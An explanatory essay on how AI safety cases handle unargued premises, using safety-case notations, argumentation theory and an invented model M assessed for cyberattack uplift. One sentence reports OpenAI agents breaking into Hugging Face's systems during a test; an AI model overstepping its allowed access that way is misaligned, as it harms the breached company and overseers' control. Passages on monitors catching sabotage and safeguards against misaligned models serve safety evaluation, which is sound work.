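# Settled and Contested Premises in AI Safety Cases

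## What a safety case is, and six premises to sort

A safety case is a document in which the people responsible for a system argue, step by step and from evidence, that it is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and driverless cars, and in the last few years developers of the most capable AI systems have started writing them too. The premises of a safety case are the statements its author relies on to reach the conclusion. The author defends some of them and assumes the rest. Anyone who has to act on the conclusion needs to examine both, because a false premise does as much damage when it is assumed as when it is badly defended, and is harder to notice when it is assumed.

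No single theory explains which premises an author should defend and which to leave alone. Safety engineers have worked out some of the useful distinctions while writing about safety cases, but others come from philosophers writing about other subjects and have to be adapted.

### Claims, argument, evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objectives are what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. The arguments are the claims that together imply the developer has met the objectives. The evidence is whatever supports those claims, such as test results, expert consultations and reports from outside testers. The scope is the set of conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who can use the system and what safeguards are in place.

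The top claim can be exact. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues count a risk as unacceptable if the system has a yearly probability of at least one in ten million of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, include the threshold in their definition, which requires the developer to show that the probability of a catastrophe during the period of use is below an acceptable level, such as 0.1%. No test measures such a number directly, so the author breaks the top claim into smaller and smaller claims until each is narrow enough to check against evidence. Authors often draw the result as a diagram in a standard notation.

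The argument is the part of a safety case that people most easily leave out. It explains why these particular results, from these particular tests, justify concluding that the system is safe enough. Without that explanation, good test results or a checklist of best practices that the developer followed do not make a safety case.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this nested structure. Its chapter on misalignment (roughly, AI models acting on aims their developers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Four subclaims support it, including that experience with earlier Anthropic models points the same way. Another of the eight is that the threat modelling is sufficient, meaning the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong, a premise many authors would have used without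 stating it.

### Who writes them, and for whom

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the United Kingdom formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl and colleagues describe the usual process, in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Sometimes the same body reviews the case and makes the decision.

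AI developers have adopted the idea at different speeds. Google DeepMind (2025) described a safety case as an "assessable argument" that the company has reduced the severe risks of a model's critical capabilities to an acceptable level. Under that policy, a corporate governance body must review and approve the case before the model reaches general availability, and the company keeps revising the case after release. OpenAI took up the idea later, after an accident in July 2026 in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational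 north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only that stage of training, not deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced.

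In 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out to collect sketches of safety cases for models more capable than any that then existed. AISI said that nobody could yet write the full versions. One reason it gave for starting early was that researchers disagree widely about how likely severe risks are and which safety methods work.

Feakins and colleagues object, from the standpoint of safety engineering, that AI safety cases mostly argue from tests of the finished model, whereas older industries build the case from the first design decision until they retire the system. They give the example of an aircraft engine, which is safe to fly because engineers made choices throughout its development that reduce the chance of harm. Tests before release are one step among many. The comparison seems fair, within limits. If they are right, an AI safety case relies unusually heavily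 on the premises that the tests were the right ones, that they revealed what the model can do, and that the model will keep behaving as it did during them.

### Why something always goes unargued

When a reviewer asks why a claim is true, the author gives a reason, which is itself a claim the reviewer can question. The chain of reasons can go on forever, return to a claim it has already used, or stop at a claim for which the author offers no reason. Nobody can write an endless document, and a circular argument doesn't help a reviewer who doubts the claim it started from. Every finished argument therefore stops at a premise that has no argument behind it.

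Philosophers call this the regress of reasons. Greek sceptics used it to argue for suspending judgement about everything, but a board that has to decide by a deadline whether to release a model can't do that.

AISI's account of red teams illustrates the regress in an actual safety argument. A red team is a group that tries to break a system's safeguards or make it misbehave. The team's failure is evidence of safety only if the team was skilled and motivated enough to have succeeded against weak safeguards, so AISI asks for a further argument that the search was reliable. The developer might point to the team's record against earlier systems, but that record matters only if those systems resembled this one, which the developer must also support. Clymer and colleagues face the same difficulty. Their argument requires the red team to be "sufficiently competitive" with real users at finding harmful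 strategies, and they concede that this could be hard to justify because the team is unlikely to think of everything.

An unargued premise is therefore not a defect in itself, since every safety case contains at least one. A reviewer's objection has to be that the author should have argued for this particular premise.

### Agreed, justified, stipulated

An author who offers no further support for a premise will often describe it as settled. "Settled" can mean at least three things, and a premise can be settled in any one of these senses without being settled in the others.

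A premise is *agreed* when the parties to the review accept it. Clymer and colleagues mention one claim a developer might make about the release setting, that companies with permission to fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes) will follow the terms of service. If the developer and the regulator both find this obvious, but neither has looked at how such companies behave or written the claim down as an assumption, the premise is merely agreed. Their agreement saves time in the meeting but does not affect what the companies will do.

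A premise is *justified* when existing evidence supports it well enough, regardless of who accepts it. Suppose a premise states that the model on the public servers is the same one the testers examined. An engineer computes a checksum of each copy, a short string of characters that almost certainly changes if anything in the file changes, and the two checksums match. Even if a reviewer who distrusts the company refuses to believe the premise, it is still justified, and nobody has had to assume it for the sake of argument.

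A premise is *stipulated* when the author assumes it for the purposes of the case, so that the conclusion holds only if the premise does. AISI notes that anybody writing a safety case now for much more advanced models will have to make assumptions about the results of future experiments. For example, an author might assume that a monitoring system catches 99 out of 100 sabotage attempts, although nobody has run the experiment and half the field may expect it to fail. The stipulation is still useful because it shows readers what would have to be true for the rest of the case to work.

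Stipulations can also have a built-in expiry. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, plus extra training that uses a set share of the original computing power. Once progress exceeds those allowances, the developer must prepare a new case.

In practice the three often coincide, which is probably why people confuse them. This causes problems when a premise passes from one reader to the next, even if no one lies. An engineer writes "we assume that users cannot fine-tune the model", meaning it as a stipulation. The reviewer does not object, so the premise now looks agreed. By the time a summary reaches the board, it presents the premise as a finding, though no one has checked whether users can fine-tune the model.

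### Six premises about a model called M

We can apply these questions to the premises of an invented example. A developer wants to release a model, M, and has to show that the release adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattack by unskilled people. The developer offers six premises.

- P1: "Meaningful help" means raising a novice's success rate on a fixed list of tasks by more than 10 percentage points.
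- P2: The list covers the attacks that matter.
- P3: The tests show the most that M can do.
- P4: In the tests, M's help stayed below the margin.
- P5: Nobody will draw more out of M after release.
- P6: Help below the margin is acceptable.

This is a small version of what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. In their standard form, a red team first identifies strategies for causing harm, then designs "proxy tasks" chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies either. The developer fine-tunes the system to do the tasks, and it still fails. The argument also holds only if fine-tuning reliably brings out capabilities, the system stays incapable throughout its use, and the red team is about as inventive as the people it stands in for. P2 to P5 follow that pattern closely.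 AISI researchers have published a much fuller template for inability arguments about cyberattacks.

To see how the conclusion follows, give the tests some numbers. Novices with an ordinary internet connection succeed at 12% of the tasks. Novices who also have M succeed at 19%. M's measured help is the difference, 7 points, which is below 10, and that is P4. By P3, 7 points is also the most that M could have added on the day of the test, however skilfully anybody had used it. P5 is the premise that this ceiling will not rise afterwards. So:

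help after release ≤ most M could add on test day = help measured in the tests = 7 points < 10 points

By P1, M will give novices no meaningful help with the listed tasks. P2 extends this claim to the attacks people worry about. P6 links the lack of meaningful help to the conclusion that the risk is not unacceptable.

Each premise is needed. Suppose that a year after release somebody connects M to a set of hacking tools, and novices now succeed at 25% of the tasks. M's help has risen to 13 points and P5 is false, even though the developer tested M properly and reported the results correctly. If instead those tools were available to anyone at the time of testing and the testers never gave them to M, P3 was false from the start, and the 7 points reflected the testers' effort more than M's ability. P2 is false if many real break-ins begin with an attacker phoning a help desk and impersonating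 an employee, but the list has no such task. A low score on the list then doesn't support the safety case's conclusion.

P1 rests on an unstated choice to judge M by its average effect across tasks. If the list has ten tasks of equal weight, an average gain of 7 points might mean that M helps a little with every task, or that it raises success on one task from 5% to 75% and does nothing for the other nine. Under P1, neither counts as meaningful help. P6 also rests on an unstated choice, because someone has to decide that the additional successes are acceptable. If 10,000 novices each make one attempt at a task from the list, a 7-point gain means about 700 more successes. P6 also has to cover the possibility that M tempts more people to try, which would add attacks without changing the success rate.

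The six premises rest on further premises, as we would expect from the regress. For instance, the novices in the tests must resemble unskilled people outside the tests, and the graders must have scored the attempts correctly. The developer could add either premise as P7, and would then have to decide whether to argue for it.

If a reviewer successfully challenges one of the six premises, the developer loses its reason for saying that M is harmless, but the reviewer hasn't shown that M is dangerous. Without P5, for example, M might still be harmless because nobody attaches the tools or because the tools make no difference.

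## Premises marked as assumptions in the notation

The common notations for drawing a safety case let an author record that a premise has no supporting argument, but they do this in different ways, which affects what a reviewer can expect from the author.

### Four marks in Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s. The current standard is the Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021). The author writes each claim in a box, called a goal, and draws arrows from it to the lower goals that support it. The lowest goals point to circles, which refer to evidence such as a test report. A parallelogram, called a strategy, can explain how the lower goals together support the higher one.

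In *OntoGSN*, Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) translated the standard into definitions and rules that a computer can apply.

- An *assumption* is "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", drawn as an oval with the letter A.
- A *justification* is a statement of rationale, drawn as an oval with the letter J. It usually explains why the author chose a strategy. Adelard's *Goal structuring notation*, a short guide from the company that makes a widely used drawing tool, gives the example of a standard that requires a certain approach.
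- *Context* is a statement or a reference to a document. It fixes what a term means, or where the system will operate.
- An *undeveloped goal* is an ordinary goal with a hollow diamond underneath, which shows that the author has not developed the argument for it.

Assumptions and undeveloped goals both lack support, but only assumptions are left unsupported "intentionally". An author uses the diamond to acknowledge that a goal still needs an argument, and the A to mark a statement they have decided not to argue for, at least in this document.

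The drawing rules enforce that decision. A supporting arrow can start only from a goal or a strategy, so an author can't attach evidence to an assumption. To argue for an assumption, the author has to redraw it as a goal. The rules are more lenient about justifications. If one needs a fuller defence than fits in an oval, the author may replace it with a goal argued for elsewhere in the safety case.

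Adelard mentions two reasons for using an explicit assumption. The author may be uncertain, or another party may be dealing with the matter. Suppose M's developer assumes that its cloud provider keeps intruders out of the servers, and also assumes that hacking tools will improve slowly. The diagram uses the same oval for both assumptions, even though the provider may have a lot of evidence for the first and probably nobody has that much for the second.

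### Six statuses in SACM

The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, publishes the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), or SACM, a common format that lets software tools exchange safety cases. The latest approved version dates from October 2023, and a beta of the next one appeared in September 2026. In SACM, every claim has an "assertion declaration" field, for which OMG defines six values. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* matches four of them to elements of GSN.

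| Value | What the author declares | GSN element |
|---|---|---|
| asserted | The claim is true (the default value) | Ordinary goal |
| needsSupport | The claim still needs further argument or evidence | Undeveloped goal |
| assumed | The author takes the claim to be true instead of arguing for it | Assumption |
| axiomatic | The claim is true as an axiom, so it needs no further argument | Justification |
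| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument defeats the claim | None |
| asCited | The claim cites another claim and takes over its status | None |

OMG explains that a reader should expect a supporting argument for an "asserted" claim, but the claim may belong to a structure that the author hasn't finished. The term therefore doesn't mean that anyone has supported the claim.

An author who calls a premise "assumed" declines to argue for it but leaves open whether somebody should. Calling it "axiomatic" makes the much stronger claim that nobody needs to. It is a little odd that GSN justifications are called axiomatic, because a justification is a reason for doing the analysis one way rather than another, and a reviewer can think it a bad reason.

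There is a smaller inconsistency in how the mapping treats context. Its text makes an explanatory context statement axiomatic, but the program code in SCSC's annex sets no value for it, so SACM's default would leave it as asserted. P1, the definition of "meaningful help", is the kind of premise an author would put in a context box. Following the text would put P1 beyond argument, while following the code would lead reviewers to expect an argument for a definition.

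SACM applies the same field to the links between claims. An author could therefore mark the step from "M scored low on the list" to "M gives little help with real attacks" as "assumed", while arguing for the claims at both ends. GSN's ovals are less direct, since the author would first have to write the step out as a statement.

### Facts, assumptions and sub-claims

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, developed the other widely used approach, which divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, write that evidence can consist of facts (such as those based on established science), assumptions, or sub-claims supported by a lower-level argument. An assumption can therefore occupy the same place in the structure as a laboratory result, whereas GSN places it beside the claim.

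The paper equates evidence with what the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the grounds of an argument, meaning the specific facts that justify a claim. Counting assumptions as evidence is a looser use of the term, but it has the advantage that a reviewer who asks what supports a claim will find the assumptions too.

Bishop and colleagues also rank types of argument. Other things being equal, they prefer deterministic arguments, such as formal proofs, to statistical ones, and statistical arguments to qualitative ones. The ranking applies to how the evidence is linked to the claim, not to the quality of the evidence. In M's safety case, the step from the novices' scores to "below the margin" is arithmetic. But if P3 is an assumption, the conclusion about M's full ability is still only as good as P3.

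### One word, two opposite duties

Clymer and colleagues use "assumption" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean a claim that the developer must argue for first because later steps depend on it. The third of the six steps in their procedure, "Justify deployment assumptions", requires developers to establish certain claims about the AI system's setting before they discuss how it behaves. One such claim is that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are secure from human actors.

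This could cause confusion, because Clymer and colleagues also summarise their safety cases in GSN. In a GSN diagram, "the weights are secure" belongs in a goal box, with evidence such as security audits underneath. If a developer copies the word "assumption" from the heading and draws the claim as an oval marked A, they declare it intentionally unsubstantiated, though the procedure requires them to substantiate it.

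The *Key Assumption Check*, a scheme from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), sets the same requirement as Clymer and colleagues. It treats any unsupported claim in an argument map as an assumption that must be justified. The reviewer asks how confident the author is and why, what circumstances or information might undermine the assumption, and whether it could have been true in the past but less so now. The last question suits P5, since a belief about what users can get out of a model becomes outdated as tools improve. But the scheme leads almost immediately to the regress of reasons. An unstated premise backs the claim by implying that it is presumably a valid assumption, and Dstl notes that this premise is itself an assumption.

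The two duties can be reconciled if they apply at different times. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, a guidance page for defence projects, allows assumptions to support claims early in a project and expects testing and analysis to replace them with evidence later. This works for P3, because the developer can spend another month trying to get more out of M. It works less well for P5, which is about what other people will do after the release. The developer can collect evidence about past models, but P5 will still be partly an assumption when the board decides.

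### Marking P1 to P6

Suppose two careful authors, Ruth and Imran, each draw the safety case for M using the same files. The files are a test report describing how hard the testers pushed M, a two-page memo on common types of attack, a plan to retest M every three months with the newest tools, and a company policy that sets the 10-point margin.

| Premise | Ruth | Imran |
|---|---|---|
| P1: what "meaningful help" means | Context; axiomatic | Context; axiomatic |
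| P2: the list covers the attacks that matter | Assumption; assumed | Goal, with the memo as evidence; asserted |
| P3: the tests show the most M can do | Goal in the main argument; asserted | Goal in a separate argument; asserted |
| P4: M's help stayed below the margin | Goal, with the test report as evidence; asserted | Goal, with the test report as evidence; asserted |
| P5: nobody will draw more out of M | Assumption; assumed | Undeveloped goal; needsSupport |
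| P6: help below the margin is acceptable | Justification; axiomatic | Assumption; assumed |

They disagree about P2 because Ruth thinks the memo is too thin to count as support. Her version gives reviewers less to check, even though it looks more scrupulous, because it takes the memo off the diagram and shows only that she has not argued the point. With Imran's version, reviewers can read the memo and object that two pages don't cover the subject.

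P3 has the same status but appears in a different place. Imran follows *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), which limits the main argument to claims with a direct role in the causal chain leading to the hazard. Reasons for trusting the evidence go into a separate "confidence argument", which a marker on the main diagram links to the relevant point. Imran moves P3 there because it is about how good the tests were. Hawkins argues that mixing the two produces long, rambling arguments in which readers lose sight of the risk. However, someone who reads only Imran's main diagram won't see the argument for P3, which may be the premise most likely to fail.

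P5 matters most in practice. Ruth reasons that nobody can test the future, so she marks the premise as an assumption and doesn't argue for it. Imran sees the retesting plan as the start of an argument and marks the rest as missing. They know the same amount about what users will do with M, but Ruth's diagram looks finished, while Imran's has a visible gap that a reviewer will ask about.

Ruth marks P6 as a justification and cites company policy, as an engineer might cite a standard. This stretches the definition, because a justification is supposed to explain a choice of approach, and P6 is a claim about which risks people should accept. Imran thinks the regulator has to decide which risks those are, so he marks P6 as an assumption in Adelard's second sense, a matter that another party addresses. After translation into SACM, Ruth's version of P6 is a claim that needs no argument, while Imran's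 is one he has only assumed to be true.

The two authors give different SACM statuses to three of the six premises. Apart from Ruth's treatment of P6, it is hard to say that either misused the notation.

### What a mark leaves out

A status records a decision by the author. OMG states that representing an argument in SACM does not imply that the argument is complete, valid or correct, and that SACM does not cover whether a separate party accepts it. None of the six values means that the reviewer agrees or that existing evidence already justifies the premise, so an author can mark a stipulated premise "assumed" whether or not it is also agreed or justified. A reviewer's question does not by itself change the status, although it does in some formal models of argument.

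The international standard for assurance cases, the general term for arguments of this kind, has a similar limit. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering. Systems and software assurance. Assurance case* describes an assurance case as including explicit assumptions but sets no requirements on the quality of the contents, so a case with very poor assumptions could satisfy it if they were written down.

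This makes an assumption node a convenient place to put a weak premise. One of the example queries that Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues designed for their software finds every bottom-level goal with no evidence attached. It returns P5 when Imran runs it on his diagram, but not when Ruth runs it on hers, because her P5 is an assumption, not a goal. To find it, she would have to think of writing another query that lists the assumptions.

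Clymer and colleagues allow developers to give each claim a probability and combine them into an overall estimate. Suppose a reviewer treats the premises as independent and is 95% confident in each of P2, P3 and P4. The probability that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. If the reviewer is 60% confident in P5, the probability that all four are true is about 51%. An author who leaves P5 out of the calculation because it is "only an assumption" has in effect given it a probability of 100%.

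The oval also does not show whether the system would be safer or more dangerous than claimed if the assumption were false. Clymer and colleagues describe a family of arguments that safeguards would stop an AI system from causing a catastrophe it could otherwise cause. The author of such an argument deliberately assumes that some users and models will pursue their best available strategy for causing one. If that assumption is false, the system is safer than claimed, so the author can reasonably leave it unargued, whereas if P5 is false, the system is more dangerous than claimed.

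Software can help once somebody has noticed that an assumption is wrong. Under Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues' rules, marking an assumption as invalid also makes the goals attached to it invalid, but marking it as valid doesn't automatically make them valid, which seems right. A parallel rule makes the attached goals *untrue* when the assumption is untrue. That goes too far, since M could still be harmless if P5 were false. In GSN, a reviewer can also attach a defeater, a recorded reason for doubt, to any element, including an assumption. Both methods depend on a person going back to the assumption and questioning it.

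The marks still help, because a reviewer can at least find an assumption drawn as an oval. Arguments written as ordinary text often contain implicit assumptions, as the UK Ministry of Defence points out. In the same guidance, the ministry warns that a poorly made diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour, and that reviewers find it harder to spot omissions than to check what is there.

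### Assuming the conclusion

An author can also assume that the system is safe and then write a safety case that confirms it. No notation has a mark for this assumption, because it appears at the top of the diagram as the claim to be shown.

Charles Haddon-Cave made the best-known complaint of this kind in the Nimrod Review, his report on the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Hawkins quotes his finding that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention. Haddon-Cave called the document a "paperwork" exercise that missed the key dangers, and insisted that safety cases "are about managing risk, not assuming safety". With that phrase he was not objecting to assumption nodes, and a case that labels every assumption could deserve the same criticism.

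Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and probably the most prominent critic of safety cases, attributes this to confirmation bias. In Hawkins's summary of her argument, people who presume that a system is safe enough look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't. If she is right, the bias will also affect which premises developers mark as assumptions. A developer who expects M to pass has good reason to run the tests behind P4 but little reason to investigate P5, because the best possible result is that nothing changes. Putting P5 in an oval lets the developer skip the investigation without breaking any rule.

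In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases but concede that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. They reject some of the criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers only ever write the safety case at the end of development.

Hawkins replies that the existing notations are good enough, but authors need a better process for using them. In his method, the author writes one level of the argument, then looks for challenges to it before writing the next, and independent reviewers examine the result. He treats the top claim as something to investigate. In his example, the top claim is that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The author's first draft is an argument that the makers have dealt with each credible hazard, and a context box defines the credible hazards as the three in the project's hazard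 log: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection.

That context box contains a premise much like P2. If the log leaves out a hazard, every claim below the top one can be true while the pump is unsafe. The pause for challenges gives the author a chance to notice this, which is better than drawing the box and carrying on. But the same author, with the same expectations and deadline, may not look hard enough, so catching a missing hazard probably depends a good deal on the independent reviewers.

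There is little data to settle this. Habli and colleagues describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor, mostly literature reviews, interviews and accounts of individual projects. They add that the evidence for most other safety activities is no better, and that the useful question is whether safety cases do better than alternatives such as detailed rules for each industry. Hawkins's pump example shows how his method works, but one example can't establish whether authors who use the method leave fewer weak premises unargued.

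## Premises both sides accept, and who must argue for the rest

An author can mark P5 as an assumption without consulting anybody, but whether the author may leave it unargued depends partly on who is reading. The developer's own security team might grant a premise that a regulator would ask about first. On this view, a premise is settled between an author and a particular audience, so it may still be open for a different audience.

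### Four accounts of common starting points

Aristotle built his theory of debate on *endoxa*, or reputable opinions. *The Aristotelian elenchus* explains that he limited these to the opinions of everyone, of most people, or of the wise (all of them, most of them, or the most celebrated). A debater reasons from endoxa to the contradictory of the opponent's claim. P2 would be reputable in this sense if the most respected specialists in computer break-ins thought the list covered the attacks that matter, even if the regulator had never considered the question. A premise does not become reputable just by sounding technical. In the *Topics*, Aristotle mentions someone who draws the semicircles in a geometrical figure wrongly, and so argues from assumptions that belong to geometry but are neither true nor generally accepted.

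In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca sorted the starting points of an argument by who can be expected to accept them. Every reasonable person, or the "universal audience", is expected to accept facts, truths (larger systems such as scientific theories) and presumptions about what normally happens. Only particular groups are expected to accept a given value. A statement no longer counts as a fact once a competent person doubts it, and the arguer must then defend it or show that the doubter is not competent. P4 could start as a fact, and P5 as a presumption at most. P6 is a value, so agreement on it between the developer and the regulator shows only what those two organisations find acceptable.

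In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed a test that relies more on record-keeping. Each participant has a *commitment store*, a running list of the statements they have asserted or conceded and not withdrawn, whether or not they believe them. The American philosopher of language Robert Stalnaker focuses instead on the *common ground*, which is whatever the participants accept for the purposes of the conversation and recognise that the others accept too, even if no one has said it aloud. If a speaker takes something for granted and no one objects, it usually joins the common ground, so an engineer's stipulation can come to look like an agreed premise.

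Suppose the regulator's representative privately doubts P3 but says in a meeting that the tests look thorough. Hamblin would count P3 as settled between the two parties, and so would Stalnaker if both then proceed on that basis. If nobody had mentioned P3, it could still be common ground, but it would not be in anyone's commitment store. Aristotle would give little weight to either the remark or the silence, because he looks to the opinion of the public or of the experts.

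### Three kinds of premise in Carneades

None of these accounts has exact rules for who must argue next when somebody raises a doubt. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) provides rules precise enough to run as a computer program.

One of their motivating examples comes from Dutch civil law. A plaintiff claims to have a contract with the defendant because he made an offer and the defendant accepted it. Even if the defendant says nothing, the plaintiff must produce evidence of the offer and the acceptance. If the defendant still says nothing after that, the court must accept the plaintiff's factual claims. The effect of silence therefore depends on the stage of the dispute, which a model can't represent if it includes only which statements follow from which.

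In Carneades, an argument consists of a conclusion, a direction (for or against that conclusion) and a set of premises. Each premise is one of three kinds:

- An *ordinary premise* always needs support, whether or not anybody has questioned it.
- An *assumption* stands until somebody questions it, and then needs support.
- An *exception* is a circumstance that would defeat the argument. The argument goes through unless somebody shows that the circumstance obtains.

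Each statement also has a status. It is *stated* once someone has used it in an argument, and *questioned* once a participant has made an issue of it. It becomes *accepted* or *rejected* when somebody with the authority to decide has done so. Whether a premise holds depends on its kind and its status together:

| Kind of premise | Stated | Questioned | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Holds only if acceptable | Holds only if acceptable | Holds | Fails |
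| Assumption | Holds | Holds only if acceptable | Holds | Fails |
| Exception | Holds unless acceptable | Holds unless acceptable | Fails | Holds |

The entries for exceptions look reversed because an exception "holds" when the defeating circumstance is absent. Ordinary premises and assumptions differ only in the "stated" column.

"Acceptable" is a technical term here. A statement is acceptable when the arguments about it meet its *proof standard*, and only *defensible* arguments count, meaning those whose premises all hold. Gordon and colleagues define three standards:

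- *Scintilla of evidence*: there is at least one defensible argument for the statement.
- *Best argument*: some defensible argument for the statement takes priority over every defensible argument against it.
- *Dialectical validity*: there is a defensible argument for the statement and none against it.

These definitions refer to one another, since whether a premise holds can depend on whether its statement is acceptable, which depends on further premises. The calculation still always finishes, because the number of arguments is finite and the model bans circular ones. A statement with no argument in its favour is not acceptable under any of the three standards. It can serve as a premise only if it is an assumption nobody has questioned, if somebody has decided to accept it, or, for an exception, if there is no evidence for it.

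### P3 and P5 before and after a question

Suppose the developer argues from premises P1 through P6 that releasing M adds no unacceptable risk. The regulator has already accepted P1, P2, P4 and P6. The developer presents P3 (the tests show the most M can do) as an ordinary premise and P5 (nobody will get M to do more after release) as an assumption. The best-argument standard applies throughout. All the evidence below is invented.

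1. The developer presents the argument, so P3 and P5 are both stated. P5 holds because it is an assumption. P3 fails because nobody has argued for it, and so the conclusion isn't acceptable, although the reviewer has not yet said a word.
2. The developer argues for P3. The testers fine-tuned M and gave it the best hacking tools available, and its scores stopped rising in the last two of six weeks. The reviewer accepts this account of the testing. P3 now has an argument for it and none against, so it holds, and the conclusion becomes acceptable.
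3. The reviewer questions P3. Nothing changes, because an ordinary premise has to pass the same test before and after the question.
4. The reviewer questions P5 without giving a reason. P5 now needs an argument and has none. It fails, and the conclusion falls with it.
5. The developer replies that nobody drew more out of its three previous models in the year after their release than the testers had. This argument uses a new assumption, that M resembles those models, and the new assumption holds because no one has questioned it. P5 and the conclusion are both restored.
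6. The reviewer points to another company's model, whose measured help rose from 6 points to 13 within four months of release when users attached new tools. The developer accepts that this happened and that the model is similar to M. P5 now has a defensible argument on each side. If neither takes priority, P5 fails again.

At step 4, the reviewer defeated the safety case just by asking a question, and could have done the same after step 5 by asking why M should resemble the earlier models. At step 6, the outcome depends on the proof standard. Under scintilla of evidence, P5 would be accepted because it needs only one argument in its favour. Under dialectical validity, it would be rejected even if the developer's argument were clearly stronger.

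A decision can end the exchange at any point. If the board accepts P5 after step 4, P5 holds, even though the developer has given no argument for it. Gordon and colleagues intend such decisions to stand in the model, but anyone can check the record to see whether the arguments justified them.

Carneades also has a loophole, because it allows a statement and its opposite to stand as assumptions in different arguments at the same time. A developer could assume in its safety case that nobody will elicit more capability from M, and assume in its sales forecast that customers will keep finding new uses for it. Both assumptions would hold until somebody read the two documents together and questioned them.

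### Choosing who carries the burden

The outcome of this example depended on what kind of premise P5 was. If the developer had entered it as an ordinary premise, the safety case would have failed from the start. If the developer had instead listed "somebody will draw more out of M" as an exception, the question at step 4 would have had no effect on its own, and the reviewer would have needed evidence like that in step 6.

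Gordon and colleagues regard the choice of who bears the burden of proof as a matter of policy for each field, but one principle they suggest is to give it to whichever side has better access to the evidence. In arguments from expert opinion, for example, the person relying on the expert should have to answer if somebody asks whether the expert's statement is based on evidence, so they model this as an assumption. They model the expert's unreliability as an exception, which the opponent must prove, because an opponent can more easily find one lapse than the other side can prove there have never been any.

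Under the principle, the developer clearly should have to argue for P3 without waiting for a question, because it has the model, the testers and the logs. P5 is harder because it is a claim that something will never happen, and by the reasoning about unreliable experts, the reviewer should have to find a counterexample. But a reviewer can't find a counterexample involving M until the public has M, and by then the attacks may have started. That seems a good reason not to treat the danger as an exception, even though the developer can't see the future either.

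The word "burden" also covers two duties that lawyers keep separate. The *burden of production* is the duty to bring enough evidence to make something an issue. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever has it loses the issue if the decision-maker remains unconvinced. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a murder trial in which the defendant claims self-defence. A defence witness testifies that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife, which meets the burden of production. A prosecution witness then testifies that the defendant had time to run away. If the two testimonies are equally strong, the claim of self-defence stands in a criminal trial, because the prosecution has to persuade the jury that it is false. The claim fails in a civil case about the same killing, because there the defendant has the burden of persuasion.

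The tie at step 6 works the same way. A regulator that accepts P5 unless the evidence against it is stronger puts the burden of persuasion on the people who fear an attack. Requiring stronger evidence for P5 shifts that burden to the company that wants to release the model. Since the evidence is the same either way, the regulator should choose the rule before the review starts.

### Prakken's four kinds

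In *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, Prakken (2010) adopted the division from Carneades, which he had helped to write, but changed the names. The change can confuse anyone who reads both papers.

| Prakken's term | What an opponent can do | Nearest equivalent in Carneades |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom | Nothing; no one can attack it | A statement with the status accepted or rejected |
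| Ordinary premise | Attack it; whether the attack succeeds depends on how the two sides compare | Assumption |
| Assumption | Attack it; the attack always succeeds | The contradictory of an exception |
| Issue | Wait; the argument is unacceptable until its author supports this premise | Ordinary premise |

If a regulator tells a developer to treat P3 as an "ordinary premise", the developer must argue for it immediately under Gordon and colleagues' definition, but under Prakken's, P3 may stand until somebody attacks it.

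Prakken's framework also has no separate status for a statement that somebody has only questioned. To attack a premise, the opponent needs an argument that conflicts with it. If P5 were one of Prakken's assumptions, the question at step 4 would not defeat it, but any counterargument would, however weak, unless the developer could defeat that counterargument in turn. If P5 were an axiom, even the evidence in step 6 could not defeat it, and it is hard to imagine a regulator agreeing to that. The definition in P1 is a better candidate for an axiom, although someone could still object that it is a bad definition.

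### How much to argue

These models determine which premises need an argument, but not how long it should be. In *Assuring AI safety*, Kaas and Habli (2024) ask how developers should explain safety claims to people with very different backgrounds, and suggest using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. The maxim of quality is not to say what you believe is false or lack adequate evidence for. The maxim of relation is to be relevant, and the maxim of manner is to be clear, brief and orderly.

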